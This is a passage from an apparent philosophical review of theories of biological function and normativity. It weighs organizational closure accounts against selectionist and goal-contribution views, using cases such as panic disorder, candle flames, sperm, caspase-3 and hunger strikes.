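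A trait malfunctions when it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Piccinini (2021), in *Teleological Functions*, describes a problem that Elselijn Kingma found with this definition. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because a poison has paralysed it. It contributes nothing in either case, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini answers that organs share limited resources. The runner's body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently, while no such trade-off explains the paralysis. This explains the stomach case well, but we also need to know what makes one function more urgent than another when the goals themselves conflict, as they do for a salmon that dies after spawning.

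Hundertmark and other selectionists have objected that if functions are regular contributions, lungs would seem to lose their function just when they were failing at it, as most might in a pneumonia pandemic that left them unable to supply enough oxygen. Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, answer that a trait's function is what it does when it does contribute. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, but those that contribute to reproduction almost always do so by fertilizing one. Hundertmark then asks whether any lungs have to be working for lungs to have their function. If some do, a bad enough pandemic would still abolish the function. If none do, traits may have functions they could never perform. A womb, for example, could have the function of releasing eggs because releasing them would be helpful.

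Dong and Piccinini also say that we should look at traits under appropriate conditions, which don't include pandemics. Millikan had already asked how anyone could specify such conditions without mentioning history. She imagines a mouse, Amos. If normal conditions are the ones mice are in on average, throwing every other mouse into outer space would change what is normal for Amos. If they are the conditions in which he would do best, they include the absence of cats. She concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which the abilities of mice have helped them survive in the past.

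Selection also comes back into the account through Dong and Piccinini's suggestion that a contribution is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it. They point out that this reverses the selectionist's order, because an effect can be selected for only if it is already a function. But their criterion still makes functions depend on possible selection, even if not on past selection.

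Dong and Piccinini think their account is mostly compatible with the organizational one and might include it. Survival and development are roughly what organizational theorists call self-maintenance, and both accounts assign functions by what a trait does now. The main difference in which goals they count is that Dong and Piccinini treat reproduction and helping others as goals in their own right, so their account easily assigns functions to testes and ovaries.

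The accounts differ more on where the standard comes from. Mossio and colleagues try to derive an organism's goals from the way it maintains itself. Dong and Piccinini describe their four goals as those that populations must pursue to continue existing. A population of mice needs some members to reproduce, but a single mouse can live out its life without doing so. If reproduction is a goal because the population depends on it, the mouse's own organization doesn't set that standard, and the norm isn't intrinsic to the mouse. The goal-contribution account also doesn't require the organism to maintain the part in return, so it loses the organizational explanation of why the part is there.

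### Four test cases

In *Biofunctions: Two Paradigms*, Millikan calls it "quite pointless" to argue over which analysis of function is the correct one, and Dong and Piccinini also accept more than one useful notion. That may settle how to use the word, but the accounts still disagree about whether an organism's present organization can set a standard for its parts.

The useless eyes of a fish whose ancestors have lived in dark caves for many generations are vestigial. Selectionists avoid giving them the function of seeing by requiring that the selection be recent. On the organizational account, they have no function because they do nothing to maintain the fish, but for the same reason the eyes of the woman born blind had no function relative to her present regime.

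Garson's theory also differs from Millikan's about the duplicate. On Garson's theory, the duplicate has no functions when it first appears, but its synapses would soon begin to compete, and those that survived would acquire functions while its heart still had none.

| | Selected effects | Generalized selected effects | Goal contribution | Organizational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | pumps because earlier hearts were favoured for pumping | same | pumping regularly helps animals survive | pumping maintains the animal, which maintains the heart |
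| Vestigial organ | no function without recent selection | same | no function without a regular contribution | no function if it doesn't help maintain the animal |
| New mutation that helps | no function yet | none until it spreads or outlasts rivals | function at once, if selection could act on it | function at once, if the organism maintains the new trait |
| Accidental duplicate | no functions | none at first, then some in the brain | functions, if resemblance is enough to class it with other organisms | functions, if its organization is enough to class it with other organisms |

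## Do the accounts pick out the right systems and the right traits?

Critics argue that organizational accounts assign functions to some things that have none and deny them to others that plainly have them. They say the accounts include too much because even a mental disorder can have a self-maintaining loop, and exclude too much because a sperm cell has a function but does nothing to keep the organism that produced it alive.

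### The leaking hose

In 1976 the American philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose leaking a gas that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal the leak. The leak is still there because it knocks scientists out, and knocking them out is a result of its being there. That satisfies both parts of Wright's formula, but nobody thinks that knocking people out is the leak's function. Boorse made the same point about obesity, which can lead to a sedentary life that keeps the person obese.

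Selected-effects theorists can dismiss both cases because neither has the right history of selection. Organizational theorists want to keep Wright's idea without requiring such a history, so they have to add some other condition. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, calls the resulting views "persistence-plus" theories and argues that none of the added conditions works. One such condition, Peter McLaughlin's requirement that the effect be good for the system, leaves unexplained what makes anything good for a system.

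The hole in the hose is easy to exclude because it lasts without any work, as a rock does. The stream of gas is harder to exclude because it is far from equilibrium, and it helps keep open the hole it depends on by knocking out the scientists who would seal it. On Bickhard's broad definition, knocking them out might serve a function for the stream, much as heat does for a flame. Mossio and colleagues can exclude the stream because it contributes to its own maintenance in only one way. A better counterexample would need several parts that do different things.

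### Schlosser's test and panic disorder

Gerhard Schlosser worked out an organizational theory in detail in 1998, and he wanted to exclude the hose too. In his definition, which Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, quote in full, F is a function of X if and only if, over a certain period and in certain circumstances,

- X is directly necessary for F to happen a little later,
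- F is indirectly necessary for X to be present later still, and
- the causal relations between them are complex.

"Complex" means the system can bring X back by different routes, depending on conditions. Garson gives the example of the mimic octopus, which can pass for a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake. The leak isn't complex in this sense, because it can only release gas. This requirement resembles Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance, which also requires a system to switch between activities.

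Garson's counterexample is panic disorder, in which a person has recurring attacks of intense fear. He relies on a theory that the psychologist David Clark proposed in 1986. Suppose a woman feels light-headed in a yoga class and takes this as the start of a heart attack. She becomes frightened and watches her body closely, so she notices more sensations, which frighten her further until she has a full attack. Afterwards the disorder keeps itself going in several ways:

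- She worries about another attack and so stays vigilant. She notices more odd sensations and has more chances to misread one.
- She avoids the posture that set off the attack, so she never learns that it is harmless, and her false belief survives.
- Each new attack strengthens both the vigilance and the belief.

Psychologists have suggested that difficulty in tolerating uncertainty also helps to maintain the disorder.

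This case seems to pass Schlosser's test. If the woman can stay away from yoga classes, avoidance protects her belief, and if she can't, her vigilance makes another attack more likely. The disorder also seems to be differentiated in the way Mossio and colleagues require, because vigilance, beliefs and attacks contribute in different ways. Yet Garson finds it absurd to say that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant, and psychologists and psychiatrists describe the disorder in terms of dysfunction.

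Garson doesn't check Mossio and colleagues' three conditions one by one. When we do, the result depends on which system we consider.

| | Helps maintain the organization (C1) | The organization produces and maintains it (C2) | The system is differentiated (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance, as part of the woman | no | yes | yes |
| Vigilance, as part of the panic disorder | yes | partly | yes |

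As part of the woman, her vigilance has no function, because watching for harmless sensations doesn't keep her alive. It may well be dysfunctional, since ordinary attention to the body helps people survive, such as when they notice serious chest pain. This agrees with what her doctor would say.

A problem arises when we treat the disorder itself as the system. C2 is marked "partly" because the attacks strengthen her vigilance, but her body builds and feeds the brain cells involved. The condition requires only that *some* constraints of the organization produce and maintain the trait, so the attacks' contribution may be enough to meet it.

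The later, stricter definition of closure excluded the flame, but read literally it seems to include panic. An attack isn't a constraint, because it is a process and is over in minutes. But the woman's vigilance and her false belief do seem to be constraints, and together they form a closed set. They shape how a sensation develops into an attack, and they stay much the same during any single attack. They also depend on each other, since each channels the attacks that renew the other.

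### Can the accounts keep panic out?

One reply is that the parts of a closed system must produce one another, not merely affect one another. According to *The Triadic Principle of Biology*, two things that influence each other form a feedback loop, but they have closure only if together they produce and maintain the constraints that make their own operation possible. Mossio and Moreno give the example of billiard balls that keep one another moving on a frictionless table. The balls transfer energy to one another but don't produce one another. Similarly, the woman's vigilance and her belief affect each other but don't produce the brain cells they depend on.

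It is hard to say how much the reply should require a system to produce. A cell doesn't make its own atoms, only the arrangement of atoms that forms a membrane. Panic disorder doesn't make brain cells, but it strengthens and renews a pattern of connections between them. If producing such a pattern isn't enough for closure, then panic lacks closure. But so does the web of habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe, because it also consists of patterns that a living body has to support. Anyone who uses this reply against panic therefore seems to give up the claim that habits are an independent source of norms.

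A second reply is that only parts of organisms have functions, and that these depend on what the parts do for the organism. Garson answers that this goes against the generality of the theory, and points out that Saborido and colleagues considered giving functions to parts of ecosystems. Their suggestion was tentative, so they could withdraw it. But they would still have to explain why the standard comes from the organism and not from the panic disorder. If they appeal to the organism's closure, and the disorder has closure too, the restriction is arbitrary.

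Montévil and Mossio's *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015) offers a less arbitrary rule, under which a set of mutually dependent constraints doesn't count as closed if it belongs to a larger closed system. This rule would exclude panic if panic were part of the woman's own closed system. Taken literally, the paper's definition does make panic part of her system, just as it joined two unrelated cats into one. But if we also require a chain of dependence from every constraint to every other, as we did to keep the cats apart, panic falls outside her system, because her heart and lungs don't depend on it. Panic is then a separate closed set that depends on her, as a parasite depends on its host.

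It might also help to reply that panic is a failure of regulation. The woman's nervous system signals danger where there is none, and her heart and lungs respond to the signal as they should. This fits the theory of malfunction in Moreno and Mossio's book, which Barandiaran criticizes. But even if that theory is sound, the reply would show only that panic is dysfunctional for the woman, not that the parts of the disorder have no functions for the disorder.

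Organizational theorists could accept that panic has functions. Garson thinks that parts of tumours have functions for the tumour, such as resisting treatments that would help the patient. He denies that panic is similar, because cancer cells compete and undergo selection within the body, which lets tumours adapt to new treatments. But he says he would be inclined to give panic functions too if it turned out to resist therapy in the same way. Panic might do so to some extent. If a therapist persuades the woman to return to her yoga class, she may sit near the door and conclude that only the door kept her safe. Her belief would then have survived the test meant to remove it, although nothing in her head need have undergone selection.

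Saborido and colleagues count it as an advantage over Schlosser's theory that theirs assigns no functions to cancerous traits, since these harm the patient. But a cancer cell is still a living cell with its own organizational closure, so on their account its enzymes have functions for the cell.

The most consistent reply is probably to accept that panic has functions of its own, which fits the earlier point that calling a norm intrinsic isn't praise. This reply also weakens Garson's appeal to scientific usage, because psychiatrists who call panic dysfunctional are talking about the patient. Oddly, though, if the disorder has its own norms, a patient who recovers has made something go wrong by a standard that nobody imposed. A theorist can say this without contradiction, but it means that a system needs much less to have intrinsic norms than the example of the heart suggested.

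### Closure as a model

Some defenders of closure think that counterexamples miss the point because closure is a very general model, not a definition. They compare it to the French engineer Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, which nobody could build but which helps people understand real engines. The biologist Richard Levins argued that a model can fully achieve at most two of generality, realism and precision. A model general enough to cover every organism may well fit some things that aren't alive. On this reading, we should judge closure by the research it leads to.

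The organizational approach has led to some research. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, for example, have modelled how mammary cells form tissue when they grow in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres. The cells rearrange the fibres, and the fibres then affect what other cells do. Researchers can add or remove constraints to find out what each one contributes.

This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't support the thesis about norms. A model only has to be useful for some purpose of the people who use it, whereas the thesis is that a heart ought to pump regardless of anyone's purposes. If a heart had a norm only because biologists find it helpful to describe the animal in a certain way, the norm would be more like a clock's than organizational theorists want.

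### Does the analyst decide what is closed?

Montévil and Mossio hold that closure determines the boundaries between biological systems, so biologists discover these boundaries rather than choose them. But to find closure, a biologist first has to decide what counts as a constraint, and that depends on the timescale. A red blood cell is stable compared with the chemical reactions inside it, but for someone studying the circulation, it is part of what flows. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) argues that constraints also change over time and are therefore processes too. On this view, closure of constraints is a special case of closure of processes, and candles and tornadoes also have closure of processes.

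Some critics go further and argue that a candle flame, described in enough detail, also has closure of constraints. The argument might start by separating the hot region around the wick from the current of rising air. The hot region vaporizes wax, and the current brings in oxygen. Each stays much the same while a particular bit of wax or air passes through. The hot region needs the current for oxygen, and the current needs the hot region for heat, so they are two constraints that do different things and depend on each other. Mossio and Bich found only one constraint in the flame, its overall pattern.

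They could reply that the hot region and the current are just two aspects of this pattern, but a flame can have the hot region without the current. Astronauts have lit candles in orbit, where hot air doesn't rise, and they burned for a while with a small round flame and no such current. So it isn't obviously a mistake to count two constraints, and if we do, the flame's heat and its air current both have functions.

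Once we have chosen a timescale, whether a system has closure is a matter of fact. For example, blood vessels do last for the time that oxygen takes to travel from the lungs to the tissues. *A Matter of Time* (2026) suggests that researchers first state what they are studying, at what scale, over what period and within what boundary. They would then test the hypothesis that this target has closure, for instance by finding out what the system regenerates for itself and what it needs from outside. Finally, they would report how strong each kind of evidence is, instead of giving a plain yes or no.

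The line between flames and organisms is then no longer sharp. An animal's heart and lungs depend on each other under almost any sensible description, while the parts of a flame do so only under some. This difference gives us good reason to be more confident that the heart has a function than that any part of a flame does. But it is a difference of degree, and Mossio and colleagues wanted to say that the parts of a flame have no functions at all.

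### Traits that do nothing for their owner

The opposite complaint is that the accounts exclude traits that do have functions, such as reproductive ones. Sperm fail C1 relative to the man who makes them, because they do nothing to keep him alive, and they fail C2 relative to the child, because the child didn't make them. Garson also mentions bee stings. A worker honeybee often dies after stinging a mammal, so her sting can hardly owe its function to keeping her alive.

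Schlosser avoids the problem by not specifying where X must reappear. His definition covers both a heart that is still in the same body a minute later and sperm that appear in a new body a generation later. The philosopher Craig Delancey objected in 2006 that these are quite different relations, and split the definition in two. A part of a complex system has a *self-sustaining* function if its effect helps to sustain that same part. It has a *self-reproducing* function if its effect helps to produce another part of the same type, in the same system or in another system of the same type.

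Christensen and Bickhard avoid having two kinds of function by treating species as autonomous systems, which sperm help to maintain. Delancey replied that it is hard to see how a species is a system of the right kind, and Saborido and colleagues agree that species have no clear boundaries or stable form. But they reject Delancey's argument that Ockham's razor favors two definitions of function because a single one would need extra theory to support it. They use the razor to argue against having two definitions where one would do.

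Their own solution is a self-maintaining system that spans generations. The argument goes like this:

1. A living body is always changing, so the body that a heart helps to maintain is never exactly the same as the body that produced the heart.
2. We still count them as one self-maintaining organization, because the earlier body passes its organization on to the later one through an unbroken material connection.
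3. A parent passes its organization on to its offspring in the same way, since some of the parent's matter becomes part of the offspring.
4. So parent and offspring together also form one self-maintaining organization, which lasts longer than either of them.
5. Sperm help to maintain this organization by helping to replace one organism with the next, and the organization produces the sperm. They therefore meet all three conditions.

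Saborido and colleagues say that the choice between the individual and the longer-lived organization is only a matter of "zooming". They add that reproduction may be the normal form of self-maintenance in simple chemical systems. A system that makes its parts faster than they decay will grow and divide, and one that makes them more slowly will disappear. A system would stay the same size only if the two rates happened to match.

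Step 3 is the weak point. An animal's later stages replace its earlier ones, but a mother and her grown children are alive at the same time, and any of them can die while the others live on. In a single system, every part must depend on every other, directly or through a chain of other parts. The family doesn't meet this requirement, because the mother's heart doesn't depend on her children's hearts.

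The worker bee is a difficult case for a different reason. She usually has no offspring, so no lineage continues through her, and her sting protects her mother and sisters. A colony would be a better choice of system, because it raises and feeds the workers that defend it. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* applies the same three conditions to social colonies.

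### Is it history after all?

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that the system that spans generations turns the organizational account into a historical one. Their argument, which Mossio and Saborido quote in *Functions, organization and etiology* (2016), uses the example of a donkey's semen. On the organizational account, the semen has a function because semen has helped to keep a line of donkeys going, and that line in turn produces semen. This means that the donkey has semen now because semen helped its ancestors to reproduce, which is much the same as what a selected-effects theorist would say.

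If so, the charge of epiphenomenalism that organizational theorists bring against selected-effects accounts also applies to their own. Artiga and Martínez add that a particular quantity of semen can't both help to maintain the line of donkeys and exist because of that help. This would be possible only if the semen of many generations were numerically the same semen, a claim they call "outlandish". They also think the problem applies to other organs. Hearts help to maintain the line too, so it would be arbitrary to base the function of semen on the line and the function of hearts on the individual.

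Mossio and Saborido accept that their account explains why parts exist, as Wright wanted, but deny that it relies on the past. They point out that no physical process literally goes in a circle. The heart at one moment helps maintain the lungs a moment later, and the lungs help maintain the heart at a third moment. We get a circle only when we count the heart at the first and third moments as the same heart and ignore the times. Closure is therefore an abstract pattern of dependence in which nothing comes before or after anything else.

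They treat generations in the same way. If a pattern of dependence between constraints repeats from parent to offspring, we can describe it as a single closed organization. That description doesn't depend on one animal being the other's parent, so the organization isn't the family line. We have to watch for some time to discover the pattern, but a trait doesn't need that long to acquire its function. Mossio and Saborido even allow for a function performed only once in the history of life. They also accept that the semen of different generations counts as the same functional trait, and think it doesn't matter whether we call it one thing or several things of one type.

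They are right that even the loop between heart and lungs depends on our counting the heart as the same over time. But we have good reason to, since the heart is a single organ that the body keeps repairing. Nothing comparable connects a donkey's semen with its father's, apart from the whole animal in between. The best reason for counting the two as the same is weaker, namely that they play similar roles in similar animals.

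Their reply also works less well for a donkey that never mates. His semen never contributes to a later generation, but surely it still has the function of fertilizing eggs. The only repeating pattern that leads to his semen runs through his father and grandfather, so its function would depend on the past again. Mossio and Saborido could compare him with other living donkeys instead, but then the standard for his semen would come from other animals. Either way, Artiga and Martínez seem to be right about this case. They are less convincing about hearts, because a heart is also part of a loop within one lifetime, which organizational theorists can cite as their reason for treating it differently.

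### Cells that destroy themselves

Appealing to a system that spans generations does little to help organizational accounts with programmed cell death, in which a cell takes itself apart in an orderly way. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, reports that about ten billion cells die this way every day in an adult human. In an embryo, the process removes the cells between the fingers, and later in life it removes cells with damaged DNA that might otherwise form tumours. An enzyme called caspase-3 carries out much of the process. It cuts a protein that inhibits a second enzyme, and the second enzyme then breaks up the cell's DNA. Biologists regard this as caspase-3's function.

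The enzyme caspase-3 doesn't help to maintain the cell, so its function would have to come from the organism. Holt sees three difficulties with this. First, Montévil and Mossio hold that only tissues and organs can act as constraints on the whole organism, because a single cell has too little effect. If so, a single enzyme inside one cell can't act as a constraint on the organism either. Second, even if we considered all such enzymes together, they would maintain the organism by destroying themselves, and so would do nothing to maintain themselves in return. Third, if the function of caspase-3 comes from the organism, it isn't clear why the function of the cell's membrane should come from the cell.

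The third difficulty seems the least serious. A part can have functions for both a cell and the organism that contains it, and can be useful to one while it harms the other. The second is serious because caspase-3 no longer fits Wright's formula, even though it breaks none of the three conditions. C2 requires the organism to produce and maintain the enzyme, but Mossio and Saborido say that this only has to last until the enzyme has done its work. Wright's formula fails because this molecule of caspase-3 is there partly because earlier ones removed dangerous cells and so kept the person alive to make more, not because of what it is about to do itself. That explanation is historical, even though the history may be only a few years long.

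Holt recommends Delancey's split definition, under which caspase-3 has a self-reproducing function because it helps to bring about more caspase-3. She accepts that this kind of function can't rest on a loop in which a part maintains itself. Some single-celled algae also destroy themselves, even though they aren't part of a larger organism that their death could maintain. Their death can benefit neighbours of the same kind, while it harms those of a different strain. Selection explains this easily, because the neighbours that benefit are relatives.

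### Which versions the objections reach

Schlosser's version can account for sperm and caspase-3 because it requires only that a trait of the same type reappear. Panic disorder remains a counterexample unless he accepts that panic has functions of its own.

Christensen and Bickhard have a better reply to the panic example than Garson allows. They can say that the disorder, like the howl of a public-address system, does too little of the work of keeping itself going, since the woman's body does almost all of it. But this reply depends on how much of that work a system must do itself, which they leave open. Sperm, stings and caspase-3 aren't a problem for their account either, because it allows a process to serve a function for any autonomous system, whether or not that system maintains the process in return. This view requires them to defend treating species as systems.

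Both kinds of objection apply to the 2009 account of Mossio and colleagues. The later definition of closure lets them exclude panic if they require a closed system to make its own material parts, but it doesn't sharply separate flames from organisms. Their treatment of reproduction relies on history or on comparison with other animals.

Barandiaran's normative field excludes panic easily, because its standard for a trait is whether it helps keep the organism alive. The theory of habits he developed with Rama has much more difficulty excluding it. They can say that a few panicky habits are like a parasite on the rest of a person's behaviour. But someone who has lived with panic for decades may have arranged work, friendships and daily routines around avoiding attacks, so that most of these habits now depend on one another and on the fear. If norms come from whatever maintains such a network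 of habits, then therapy threatens what this person's habits require.

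## Does a condition of survival amount to a norm?

A network of habits that has grown up around panic may last only if the panic continues, but hardly anyone would conclude that the person ought to go on panicking. Organizational theorists draw the same kind of conclusion about hearts, where it sounds much more natural. At its core, the argument that Mossio and colleagues gave for this comes down to:

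1. The system exists only if it behaves in a certain way.
2. Behaving in that way is part of how the system keeps itself in existence.
3. So the system ought to behave in that way.

The word "ought" appears only in the conclusion, and it isn't obvious what in the premises could justify it. Both premises are true of a hurricane, for example. Its winds evaporate warm seawater, and the vapor rises and gives off heat as it condenses into cloud. The heat makes the air rise faster, which draws in more air at the surface, and the stronger wind evaporates more water. So a hurricane exists only if its winds keep drawing heat from the sea, and those winds help sustain it. But a hurricane that dies out over land hasn't failed to do what it ought to have done.

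Organizational theorists can answer that a hurricane is the wrong kind of system, because it lacks closure of constraints or has nothing to regulate it. This answer excludes the hurricane, but it doesn't explain why a condition of survival amounts to a norm for the systems that remain.

### The missing premise

Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, argues that a condition of survival doesn't amount to a norm even in self-maintaining systems. Rain exists only if the sun warms the water, but nobody infers that the sun ought to warm the water. The sun doesn't depend on the rain, so Corti also considers a case of mutual dependence, in which two constraints each channel a process that produces the other. If either stops working, both disappear. The causes are arranged differently here, but they are still only causes, so a condition can be internal to a system without being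 a norm for it.

Garson used panic disorder to argue that organizational accounts assign functions to the wrong things. Corti thinks this odd result comes from a bad inference, and that the inference is just as bad when it gives the result we expect, as it does with the heart.

The phrase "otherwise it would cease to exist" could be read as a point about concepts, since some organizational theorists treat closure as a pattern outside time. On this reading, nothing outside a closed set could count as a constraint of the relevant kind. Corti replies that we also can't understand the word "wife" without the idea of a spouse. That tells us how to use the word, and every concept comes with such rules.

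Corti suggests two reasons why it is tempting to infer a norm from a condition of survival. People already value living things, so the end of an animal seems to them like a loss, while the end of a rain shower doesn't. Theorists also write that organisms "do" things "in order to" exist, which is how we describe people who act on intentions, although in the theory doing something only means causing it.

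We can make the argument valid by adding the premise that if a system keeps itself in existence by its own activity, it ought to do what its existence requires. How we could support this premise depends on what "ought" means.

### Three readings of "ought"

To say that a heart ought to pump could mean that

- pumping counts as success, and not pumping as failure, by some standard,
- pumping is good for the animal, or
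- someone has a reason to keep the heart pumping.

Meeting a standard, being good for something, and giving someone a reason to act are different. A sharp blade meets the standard for knives, but sharpness doesn't benefit the knife. Nor does anyone have a reason to leave a stagnant pond there just because it is good for mosquitoes.

Mossio and colleagues need only a standard of success, because they want to know which of a heart's effects to judge it by. The original premises come close to supplying one. Whether something a heart might do meets the animal's conditions of existence doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But we still need to know why these conditions, rather than others, set the standard, just as we did with Christensen and Bickhard's choice of cohesion.

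One option Corti offers organizational theorists is to stipulate that conditions of survival are norms, and to justify the stipulation by its explanatory value, as Millikan did with her theoretical definition of function. There is good reason to choose this standard, since an animal that doesn't meet the conditions of its survival soon stops meeting most other standards. The resulting norms would be objective in roughly the way heights above sea level are. Surveyors chose, for good reasons, to measure from the sea, but a mountain's height above it doesn't depend on them. However, a valley below sea level hasn't failed at anything, so a theorist who wants "failure" to mean more than falling below a line needs a stronger claim.

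Many authors seem to make claims about what is good for a system, such as Vehkavaara with "natural self-interest" and Allen and Bickhard with "normative stake." Claims about reasons are rarer and appear mainly when philosophers try to extend biological norms to human conduct.

### Does the organism set the standard?

Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, argue that health is a value in nature. They are answering the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky, who distinguishes describing a bodily state from valuing or disvaluing it, and holds that calling a part dysfunctional already disvalues its state. Saborido and Moreno reply that an organism's norms are its own conditions of existence, so they don't come from an observer. They agree with James Lennox that health is an "objective value", meaning that some activities contribute to continued life and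 others detract from it, and we can find out which by investigation.

This shows that observers don't decide what an organism needs. But they don't decide what a hurricane needs either, so it doesn't yet show that meeting such needs is good.

Saborido and Moreno have a better reply, which they take from the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem. He thought that living things establish norms as well as follow them, and that a healthy organism can establish new ones when its surroundings change. In Saborido and Moreno's version, an organism regulates itself in ways that reduce its risk of losing a function. It therefore acts on the difference between better and worse conditions, whether or not an observer draws that distinction. A hurricane doesn't regulate itself this way, since it doesn't change course to avoid land, where it would weaken.

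The best reason for preferring survival to every other standard is probably that the organism's own behaviour already favours it. But that behaviour doesn't always favour survival. Pacific salmon find their way upstream with great precision, spawn and die. Bich distinguishes a goal from a state in which a process merely ends up, so he can deny that death is a goal for the salmon, but it is harder to deny that spawning is one. If an organism's norms are whatever its regulation works towards, the salmon's norms include spawning, and so they don't all come from its own conditions of existence. A theorist who counts only regulation that favours survival has chosen that standard before looking at what the organism does.

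### McLaughlin on what is good for a system

The philosopher Peter McLaughlin openly accepts that functions involve something good. As Holt presents his theory, Y is the function of X only if

- X does Y or makes it possible,
- Y is good for some system, and
- Y helps to produce or renew X by being good for that system.

The requirement that a function benefit something is meant to exclude cases like the leaking hose. In another such case, a stick in a stream creates a backwash that pins it against a rock. Creating the backwash isn't the stick's function, because nothing benefits from it.

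McLaughlin explains which things can benefit by looking at what they characteristically do. A torpedo characteristically explodes, and an efficient detonator helps it do so but is hardly good for it. An organism characteristically renews itself. McLaughlin concludes that whatever helps it do this is good for it, because it also preserves the organism. He thinks organisms therefore also end a regress. If a hammer is useful for driving nails, and the nails are useful for building a shelter, we eventually need something that benefits and isn't merely useful for something else.

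Holt objects that McLaughlin has assumed that continuing to exist is good. A steady heartbeat is good for self-renewal in the same sense that sharpness is good for cutting. To call the heartbeat good for the animal, McLaughlin must also hold that the animal is better off if it continues to exist, and no description of how organisms renew themselves establishes that. If continuing to exist is good for anything that renews itself, it is also good for flames and hurricanes. Holt adds that all organisms die and many seem organized to die, so calling living good and dying bad requires a further assumption.

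Holt is right that this is a further assumption, but it might still be true. Most of us think it is usually bad for a dog to die young, but the obvious explanation is that the dog loses years of play, food and company. A bacterium has nothing like that to lose. If this is why death is bad for the dog, then the life it would have had is what is good, and survival matters because the dog needs it to have that life.

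Even if persistence is good, we still need to know which system it is good for. García-Valdecasas argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) that organizational approaches can't identify an ultimate beneficiary, whether they rely on closure, self-determination or autonomy. When a damaged cell destroys itself, the person benefits and the cell ceases to exist, yet both are self-maintaining systems. If a theorist replies that each has its own good, then goods of this kind exist almost everywhere, and many of them, such as a tumour's, give nobody a reason to promote them.

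### Natural goodness

The philosopher Philippa Foot held that deep roots are good in an oak because they help it to flourish as an oak, and that moral virtue is good in human beings in the same way. Critics reply that functions in biology have nothing to do with flourishing. Male elephant seals, for example, fight for control of a harem. Selection favoured this behaviour because the winners left more offspring, even though the fighting often injures the seals and sometimes kills them.

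Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, answers that these critics consider only selected effects. Organizational functions serve the organism that has them, so they are closer to what Foot had in mind. But Moosavi doesn't think we can define these functions in purely causal terms, because panic disorder meets the causal criteria but has no welfare of its own.

Moosavi also argues that welfare isn't the same as being able to survive in a wide range of conditions. People with Laron syndrome don't respond to growth hormone. They are very short and prone to obesity and some other health problems, but they have a normal lifespan and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Their unresponsive receptors may well help them survive, yet doctors regard them as malfunctioning. Moosavi concludes that an organism maintains itself well only if it does so in a way that fits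 the rest of its flourishing, which includes growth, reproduction and, in human beings, acting on reasons. Violence and deceit might therefore help someone survive without being functions of that person's character.

Laron syndrome is a good counterexample to viability as a measure of welfare, but selectionists can explain why it counts as a malfunction without mentioning flourishing. Selection favoured growth hormone receptors because they bind the hormone, and in people with the syndrome they don't.

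Moosavi's argument also reverses the organizational one. Mossio and colleagues start from self-maintenance and try to derive norms from it, while Moosavi has to know what counts as an organism doing well before deciding whether it maintains itself properly. The organizational account then supports natural goodness only because Moosavi's use of it already assumes a standard of goodness. Moosavi accepts that biology can't fully explain human flourishing, which seems sensible. But if people have a reason to be honest, it doesn't come from their self-maintenance.

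### Hegel's sick animal

G. W. F. Hegel looked for the standard in the relation between an organism's parts and the whole. In *The ‘Is’ and the ‘Ought’ of the Animal Organism* (2022), Corti reads him as a forerunner of the organizational account. Hegel described the organism as made up of systems that together maintain it, though each also takes what it needs from the others. In his view, an animal is diseased when one of these systems isolates itself and works against the activity of the whole.

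This fits panic disorder well, and it lets us call the disorder an illness without comparing the patient with other people. But it assumes that the whole takes priority over the system that has broken away, and someone who thinks panic has its own norms would ask for a reason to accept that.

Hegel does judge undeveloped organs by comparing them to a "universal type" of the animal. Corti reads this type as a form of organization, not a species. But it still isn't the organization of the animal in question, so it can't be the source of an intrinsic norm. Corti finds in Hegel a view about where biological norms lie, but no argument from what an organism needs to what it ought to do.

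Hegel thought that some human norms differ from those of other animals. *Hegel on spirited animals* connects a distinctive kind of norm with our ability to say "I", which shows that we are conscious of ourselves. A self-conscious animal can ask whether to go on living and decide that something else matters more.

### Aims that cost a life

Many human aims do nothing for survival, and some lead to death. *Forging Life into a Weapon* describes the "death fast" of political prisoners in Turkey, a collective hunger strike that lasted almost six and a half years. A photograph shows one former prisoner, Sevgi Erdogan, on the 250th day of her fast, emaciated and close to death. By the standard of her body, she urgently needed to eat, although doing so would have counted as a failure in her protest.

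Hunger strikers often take water, salt and sugar to last longer. They need their hearts to keep pumping for as long as the protest requires, so the body's norms still matter to them, even though survival isn't their goal.

Such an aim doesn't seem to be derived from anyone else's, since a hunger striker may persist when her family, her jailers and even her own party beg her to stop. One could still deny that the aim is intrinsic to her, but then it is hard to see whose it is. If it is hers, intrinsic norms have some source besides the conditions of existence.

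Harmless aims, such as proving a theorem, raise a similar problem. Barrett points out that in the original enactive theory, norms of viability only rule things out, so they give no reason to prefer a correct proof to a mistaken one.

In *The Normativity of Group Agents*, Lewis-Martin allows for further norms of this kind. A group's minimal norms come from what it needs to remain viable, but it can also adopt norms that are unrelated to its viability or even reduce it, as long as it stays viable. For example, a fast-food chain might close on Sundays because of its founders' religion, and a clothing company might pay more for ethically sourced materials. An individual's interest in theorems could fit the same pattern, but a fast to the death could not, because the person doesn't survive it. The account also doesn't explain where an individual's further norms come from, because the chain gets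 its norms from people who already have them.

### Habits, identity and reasons

Barandiaran and Rama could look for the hunger striker's norm in her habits. Someone who has spent years in a political movement has loyalties, routines and ways of dealing with guards that depend on one another, and giving in might damage them more than hunger does. This may explain why strikers find it so hard to stop. But death destroys all of these habits, so if the standard is that they should last, she ought to eat and rebuild what she can. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the standard is how well her goals and habits fit together now. That may be reasonable, but it is no longer a standard of self-maintenance. It also doesn't easily explain why a first-time protester should keep refusing food when all her habits favour eating.

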